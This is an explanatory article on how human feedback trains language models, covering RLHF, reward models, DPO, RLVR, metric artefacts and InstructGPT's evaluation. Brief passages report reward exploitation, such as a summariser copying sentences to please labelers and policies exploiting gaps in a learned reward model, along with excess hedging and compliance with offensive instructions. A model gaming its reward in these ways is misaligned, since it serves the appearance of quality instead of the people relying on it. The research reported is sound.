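# How human feedback shapes language model quality, and whether combining models yields nonlinear gains

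## Language models, feedback and what counts as a nonlinear gain

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first create a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then use a far smaller amount of human input, in the form of example answers and judgements about answers, to turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

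*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result prompted much discussion of how far human feedback can improve a model. If a little feedback can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, other small additions might too, and a second model working alongside the first is an obvious candidate. People call the hoped-for gains "disproportionate" or "nonlinear", and they mean several different things by these terms.

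### Continuing text and answering questions

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, and to Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on it. Both models name George W. Bush. The base model then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and a calendar entry for 2009, while Tülu adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were a line on a random web page.

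Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest fix. Developers train the base model further on example answers, usually ones that people wrote or chose. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies, so a good reply becomes the likely continuation of a request.

People give feedback on the model's own answers, usually by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such comparisons to build a model of human preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards one particular answer, while preference training works on whole answers and also provides information about which ones to avoid.

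An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, over many steps. Willison (2025) settled on much the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A multi-agent system is several agents that pass information to one another. Some papers use "agent" more loosely. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, defines an agent as a role description plus instructions for behaving, so one model under three different prompts (decomposer, solver, verifier) counts as three agents. A "team" in this literature may therefore contain only one model.

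### Win rate, accuracy and pass rate

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers compare models by win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to the other's. A win rate of 50% means the two models are tied. The judge can be a person but is often another language model. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of this kind, gives both models a fixed set of 805 prompts and has a judge model choose between their answers, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes.

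A win rate depends on the opponent, and it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. A model that beats its rival 80% of the time may be far better, or only slightly better on nearly everything. Model judges also have biases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, when human annotators called a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. To correct for this length bias, AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. Earlier work reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges also tend to favour text they generated themselves.

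*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge sees its answer first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was about 7 points, and 70% of the improvements were below the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the position effect on average, but it doesn't make up for having too few prompts. A reported gain of three or four points in win rate deserves little weight without an error bar.

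Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known right answer that a model gets right. It is easier to score, but it depends on how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, excludes any question that leading models could already answer when it was compiled. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam when it appeared in early 2025, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests (University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). This filtering also matters when models are combined, because a question set built from one model's failures makes any partner that fails on different questions look better than it is.

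Pass rate is the share of attempts that pass an automatic check, typically a set of tests run on a piece of code, and it is only as good as that check. Li scored programming answers on whether the code was syntactically valid, and both systems got 100%, so the scores don't show whether either program worked. An average pass rate also hides how successes are spread across tasks, which matters a great deal for repeated sampling. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and a model that has a 50% chance of solving each task both have a pass rate of 50%. If each model gets ten independent tries per task and any success counts, the first stays at 50% while the second reaches 99.9%.

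### A jump, increasing returns, complementarity

A hypothetical assistant gives acceptable answers to 30% of prompts. That rises to 60% after 1,000 comparisons, 64% after 2,000 and 65% after 3,000. This is a one-off jump, a large gain from a small amount of feedback. Extrapolating from the first 1,000 comparisons would badly overestimate the gain from the next 1,000.

Increasing returns means that each further unit of input adds more than the unit before. A second invented assistant also starts at 30, and goes to 31, 33, 37 and 45 with successive batches of 1,000 comparisons. The first batch added almost nothing, so there was no jump, and a developer who stopped there would have missed the larger gains from later batches.

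Models are complementary when together they achieve more than the best of them could achieve alone with the same total budget. Suppose that on a budget of $10, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks, model B solves 55, and the pair sharing the $10 solves 66. The pair is complementary. If the pair then solves 68 tasks at $20 and 69 at $40, while A alone solves 62 and 63, the pair is complementary at all three budgets even though its returns diminish.

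A team's gains can also grow with each added agent while the team still does worse than a single agent with the same budget. For example, teams of one, two, three and four agents might solve 40, 42, 46 and 54 tasks, so each extra agent adds more than the last. But if a single agent given the budget of two, three or four agents solves 45, 52 and 60, it beats the team at each of those sizes. Much of the dispute over multi-agent systems is about whether anyone ran this equal-budget comparison.

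### What a doubling buys

Two measurements are enough to show a one-off jump. The other shapes need a curve, and the most useful thing to check on it is how the gain changes when the input doubles. The gains below are invented and are given in points above the starting score.

| Shape | 1,000 labels | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | Effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | doubles the gain |
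| Logarithmic | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | adds a fixed 5 points |
| S-shaped | 1 | 4 | 15 | 32 | 38 | adds little, then a lot, then little |
| Superlinear | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 25.6 | more than doubles the gain (here, quadruples it) |

All four are between 25 and 38 points at 16,000 labels, so it would be hard to distinguish them with a single before-and-after comparison at that size.

Researchers often plot the logarithmic curve with the input on a logarithmic axis, where it becomes a straight line. Readers can easily mistake this line for steady progress, although each equal step along it requires twice (or ten times) as much input as the one before. Hick's law, which Li cites, is a familiar example from psychology. Under this law, the time a person needs to choose among *n* equally likely options grows as *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1), so doubling a long list adds only a roughly constant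 delay.

Superlinear growth cannot last on any score with a ceiling. An accuracy that climbs faster and faster must flatten before 100%, and what looked like increasing returns was then the lower half of an S. S-curves can run downhill too. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini synthetic libraries of "skills" (short descriptions of operations) and asked them to pick the right one for a task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to roughly 20% at 200. The fitted curve was

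accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*S*/κ)^γ),

where *S* is the number of skills, α the accuracy with a small library, κ the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ the steepness. For GPT-4o-mini κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72. On those values, going from 10 to 20 skills costs about 5% of the maximum accuracy, going from 40 to 80 costs 25%, and going from 80 to 160 costs 28%. Li calls the pattern a phase transition, which seems too strong for a curve this smooth, but the practical point holds: tests with ten skills would have given little warning about a hundred.

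### When the metric makes the jump

The shape of a curve also depends on which metric is plotted. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 0.11 at *p* = 0.80, 0.20 at 0.85, 0.35 at 0.90 and 0.60 at 0.95. Each five-point rise in step accuracy raises task success by a larger amount, first 9 points, then 15, then 25. Task success therefore shows increasing returns even though step accuracy, measured on the same model's outputs, rises in a straight line.

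Both charts are correct. Someone who needs all ten steps does get more than five times as many finished tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this arithmetic. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and any error makes the whole task fail, the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% step accuracy and 138 steps at 99.5%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of the task, so gains that look negligible on short questions may matter a lot in long tasks.

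The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and that the model never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds in practice. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and found that models became more likely to err when they could see their own earlier errors. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason at length before answering. Even so, the formula helps explain reports of large improvements from adding a reviewing agent. An agent that raises step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the success rate by five percentage points on a one-step task and by 25 on a ten-step task.

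This effect was central to an argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They assumed that the chance of getting a single token right improves smoothly with model size. If a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right, it measures that chance raised to the power *L*, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply.

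In arithmetic tests of the GPT-3 family, four-digit addition appeared suddenly in the largest models when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs improved gradually with model size when scored by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, and separating easy from hard questions, before claiming a jump in ability.

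Later work has shown that a better metric does not remove every threshold in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On four exam and mathematics benchmarks, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and for the two exam benchmarks the threshold also appeared under continuous metrics. Below that loss, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping.

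In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times from different random starting points, after resetting its last layers. They used a fixed mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. The runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. Across model sizes, the probability of ending up in the higher-scoring group could rise smoothly while results from single runs appeared to jump, so a jump between one small model and one large model may be partly due to chance.

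The most direct evidence comes from individual training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. Even on the simple task of repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. A scoring threshold could not have produced this jump, because probability is continuous. The rise coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, and copying the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. The models were small and the tasks narrow, but the results rule out the view that every sudden gain is an artefact of measurement.

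## How training on human feedback works and how it developed

InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, is still the usual example of RLHF. They trained the models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on comparisons to predict human preferences, and reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Most later methods change or drop one of these stages.

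### Example answers and comparisons

The procedure starts with prompts, most of which OpenAI took from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT in its web interface, with a limit of 200 per user. Few people sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so labelers had to write prompts themselves for the first version of InstructGPT. Almost half of the prompts used for comparisons asked for a piece of writing, and over 96% of the data was in English.

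Labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning made 16 passes through these examples. Prediction error on held-out examples, the usual measure, showed that the model was overfitting after one pass. Labelers still preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so even at this stage, better prediction of human text did not necessarily mean better answers.

The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to each new prompt. It picks each token at random in proportion to the token's probability, so the same prompt yields different answers, and a labeler says which is better. The main reason for asking labelers to compare answers, according to Lambert, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives, and a model can learn from a pair even when both answers are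 wrong.

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

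### Turning comparisons into a score

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer. In place of probabilities for the next token, it outputs a single number for a whole answer. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The comparisons determine the scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from paired contests:

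P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, a gap of three gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

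Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)),

averaged over all comparisons. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Adjusting the reward model to lower the average loss pulls the scores of preferred answers up relative to those of rejected ones.

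The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to the same prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero.

The model also represents everyone's preferences on a single scale, which is a simplification. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate of agreement, a reward model could predict an individual labeler's choice at most about 84% of the time, and it could reach that ceiling only if labelers split 84% to 16% on every pair (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

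### Training the policy against the score

The language model in training is now called the policy. It receives a prompt and samples an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning methods don't work here because an answer is a series of discrete choices, so it doesn't change smoothly when the parameters change slightly. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

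The reinforcement learning stage needs no further human labels, because the reward model can score as many answers as the developer can generate. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, all without human labels.

Left to itself, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the full objective is to maximise

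expected *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model (normally the supervised fine-tuned model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] over answers the policy produces. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty on that answer is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The change is worthwhile only if the answer's score is high enough to offset that penalty.

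This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100%. In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescale. An invented case with only three possible answers shows what β does:

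| Answer | Score | Reference model | Best policy, β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 66% |

With a large β, the policy stays close to the reference model, and with a small β, it puts most of its probability on the top-scoring answer. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the policy does too, whatever the answer's score, because the solution only reweights answers the reference model could already produce.

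Nobody can compute the solution directly for real text, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2 chooses each token from 50,257 options, so the sum has more than 10¹¹² terms even for continuations of 24 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error.

### From simulated robots to assistants

The modern version of the method was first used on tasks that didn't involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the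 true reward. In under an hour, and with 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

Training on Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with uneven results. In the driving game Enduro, the system beat one trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because labelers gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

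The trained reward model made training on human feedback practical. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than any person could give, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a model in the person's place cut the human input by a factor of about 1,000. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labelling at the US minimum wage. They also found that people were more consistent when making comparisons than when giving absolute scores, and that the comparisons had to continue during training. When people made all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to endless rallies.

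In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They reused the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music. In these experiments, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. About 5,000 judgements, each a choice among four continuations, were enough to train a model whose text people preferred 86% of the time. They trained the policy on 2 million sampled continuations, about 400 for every human judgement.

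They also compared PPO with the exact solution, the best possible policy, on a task with a known reward. They estimated this policy by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

Summarising was harder, and a model trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries whole from the source, and 98% in its news summaries. Labelers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which worried the researchers. They had told labelers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying did keep the summaries truthful, as 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 for a model trained on human-written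 examples. However, the researchers agreed with their labelers on only 46% of four-way choices, while they agreed with each other on 60% and random guessing would give 25%. They concluded that collecting labels while the model was training had made quality control too difficult.

In the follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how people gave feedback. They sent labelers comparisons in large batches and retrained the model between batches. They also gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on two-way choices, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for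 a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 labels used to train the copying model, so the number of labels can't explain much of the improvement. Better labelling doesn't explain all of it either, because the models were also larger and started from supervised fine-tuning. Still, comparing the two projects suggests that the amount of feedback can't be measured by the number of labels alone.

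InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of prompts customers submitted. About 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, supplied the example answers and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the stated preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

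The main technical addition dealt with a side effect. Training on preferences lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard language benchmarks. OpenAI countered this by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which added a third term to the objective:

expected *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · expected log π(pretraining text).

The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict web text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding the term greatly reduced the performance drops on the benchmarks and made little difference to labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

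A month later, Anthropic described a similar system for conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It started from a 52-billion-parameter model that had learned to behave as if its prompt contained a set of example dialogues, and it used no written example answers. At each turn, crowdworkers saw two replies and chose one to continue with. They could indicate how strongly they preferred it, but the training dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally.

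Anthropic's other departure was to repeat the cycle, because it expected a reward model trained on mediocre answers to be poor at distinguishing between good ones. The first round used only the starting model and gathered 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the second round, the system typically generated 16 replies and showed people the ones that an early reward model scored highest. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. Then, for about five weeks, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week and collected another 22,000 comparisons by putting the new policies in front of crowdworkers. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on first-round data, 70% on the second and 67% on the last, so the comparisons got harder as the answers improved. Even with datasets of equal size,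 crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on data from all the rounds.

Bai and colleagues' work suggests that some parts of the training method matter less than the theory implies. They set β so low, at 0.001, that the KL penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have left the penalty out. The models also improved even though crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

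How the question was framed mattered more. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply at each turn of the conversation. This produced plenty of data on what to avoid but almost no examples of how to decline a request well. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user showed any hint of displeasure.

### Direct preference optimisation

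By 2022, a full RLHF run involved the policy, a reference model, a reward model and usually a fourth network to estimate the expected reward, and the policy had to generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that most of this is unnecessary if the comparison data already exists. Its method, DPO, can be derived from the exact solution above in a few lines.

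The solution gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

The troublesome *Z*(*x*) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels:

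P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π*(A|*x*)/π_ref(A|*x*)] − β log[π*(B|*x*)/π_ref(B|*x*)]).

The reward has dropped out, and the formula now predicts people's choices from the probabilities that two language models give to the answers. DPO puts the policy in the place of π* and trains it with the reward model's own loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)]).

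At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. With β at 0.1, a prediction of 73% requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. If each answer is 100 tokens long, this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token in the preferred answer and a 5% fall for each token in the other.

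The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the current prediction is. A pair that the policy ranks correctly by three points gets a weight of 0.05, and one that it ranks wrongly by three points gets 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the need to generate answers during training. It keeps the comparisons, the reference model, β and the Bradley-Terry assumption. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

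DPO and RLHF are exactly equivalent only at the optimum, and they use data differently during training. RLHF's reward model can score answers that no labeler has seen, including the policy's latest ones, whereas DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. When those pairs came from a different model, as they may have, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the two models but doesn't remove it.

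### Human preferences beside checkable answers

A program can check some answers without a human judge, by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. In *DéjàQ* (2026), the RLVR objective is the same as the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, except that *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

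The exact solution also applies here. If the reference model gets a question right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy gets it right 65% of the time. If the reference model never gets a question right, there are no correct answers to reweight.

Many developers run RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO that doesn't need an extra network to estimate the average reward. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal, so developers have to find questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

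*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program gives the same verdict every time and uses very little compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps the policy can exploit. Similarly, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check, which kept reward model noise from swamping the training signal.

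That choice depends on the tasks. No program can decide whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't determine how much to reward style or brevity. For open-ended tasks, some developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each response against them one by one. The reward then depends heavily on how well that model grades.

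The standard recipe has changed a good deal over a few years. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023. By 2024, when Llama 3 and Tülu 3 came out, open recipes ran from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to RLVR, while closed developers used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central. Recipes in 2026 use many specialist models, along with methods for training one model on the output of several of them.

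Developers still use human preferences. According to Lambert, preference training mostly improves style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, while RLVR improves performance on checkable problems. Much human effort now also goes into writing prompts and devising tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some preference data comes from users who pick the better of two chatbot answers, though a company may use those choices only to evaluate its models.

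Buying comparisons has become a substantial business, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor typically delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer often discards much of the early data while the two sides refine the instructions. The buyer wants comparisons between answers from its own current models because other models' answers differ in ways that make the data less useful. A delay can therefore leave the buyer with outdated data. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model. Many newcomers use judgements from other language models instead of human data.

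The leading developers do not disclose how much human preference data they use to train their current models, or how it compares with the amount of feedback from other models. Lambert, who has trained such models, says the balance is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has published its full human preference data along with its collection methods. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Most of the detailed public evidence about human feedback therefore comes from experiments between 2017 and 2022, on models far weaker than today's.

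## How much human feedback improved model answers

Ouyang and colleagues ran the most detailed of those early evaluations, on InstructGPT. Most of the judges were contractors who had supplied the training data, but the test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training. The judges compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning alone. They also rated answers from 1 to 7 and flagged specific faults, such as ignoring part of the instruction.

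By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. When labelers directly compared the largest versions of the two models, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 prompted with examples 71% of the time (±4 points).

The evaluation used prompts that customers had written for early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

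In some comparisons, InstructGPT's answer was clearly better than GPT-3's. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. But InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

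InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising, labelers found made-up material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common falsehoods, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69% for the largest model. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the share rose only from 24% to 32%, partly because InstructGPT more often declined to answer.

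The toxicity results depended even more on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction the two were about equal, and when told to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Feedback had made the model better at following instructions, including offensive ones. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

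### Prompting, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

The gain over plain GPT-3 has three parts, and the one that took the least effort needed no training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before customers' instructions, and they kept the text that the reward model scored highest. Adding it to GPT-3's prompts cut InstructGPT's advantage from odds of 5.7 to 1 (85%) to 2.4 to 1 (71%), which is about half of the gap on the logarithmic scale used in the Bradley-Terry formula.

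Ouyang and colleagues ranked GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' example answers above prompted GPT-3, but gave no direct win rate between the two. The type of example mattered a great deal. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language tasks as instructions. These models were only about as good as prompted GPT-3, and worse than the model trained on labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

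Reinforcement learning added a further large gain, as labelers preferred InstructGPT to the fine-tuned model 73% of the time. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning started from a different fine-tuned model, which was trained on the examples for two passes instead of 16 and also trained on some pretraining text.

The three parts don't add up neatly. InstructGPT's win rate was slightly higher against the fine-tuned model than against prompted GPT-3, which should have been the weaker opponent. That difference is within the error margins, but the FLAN model shows a similar discrepancy. FLAN won 30% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned model, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time. A single scale of quality evidently doesn't describe these preferences well, so any exact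 division of the credit would be more precise than the data justify.

How much each training stage contributes also depends on what is measured. On TruthfulQA, under the standard prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised the largest model's share of true and informative answers only from 25% to 27%, and nearly all of the improvement came with reinforcement learning.

### The alignment tax

Benchmark scores dropped during feedback training. OpenAI called this drop an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid techniques with a high one. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives scores for the released recipe, which mixed in pretraining text.

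| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
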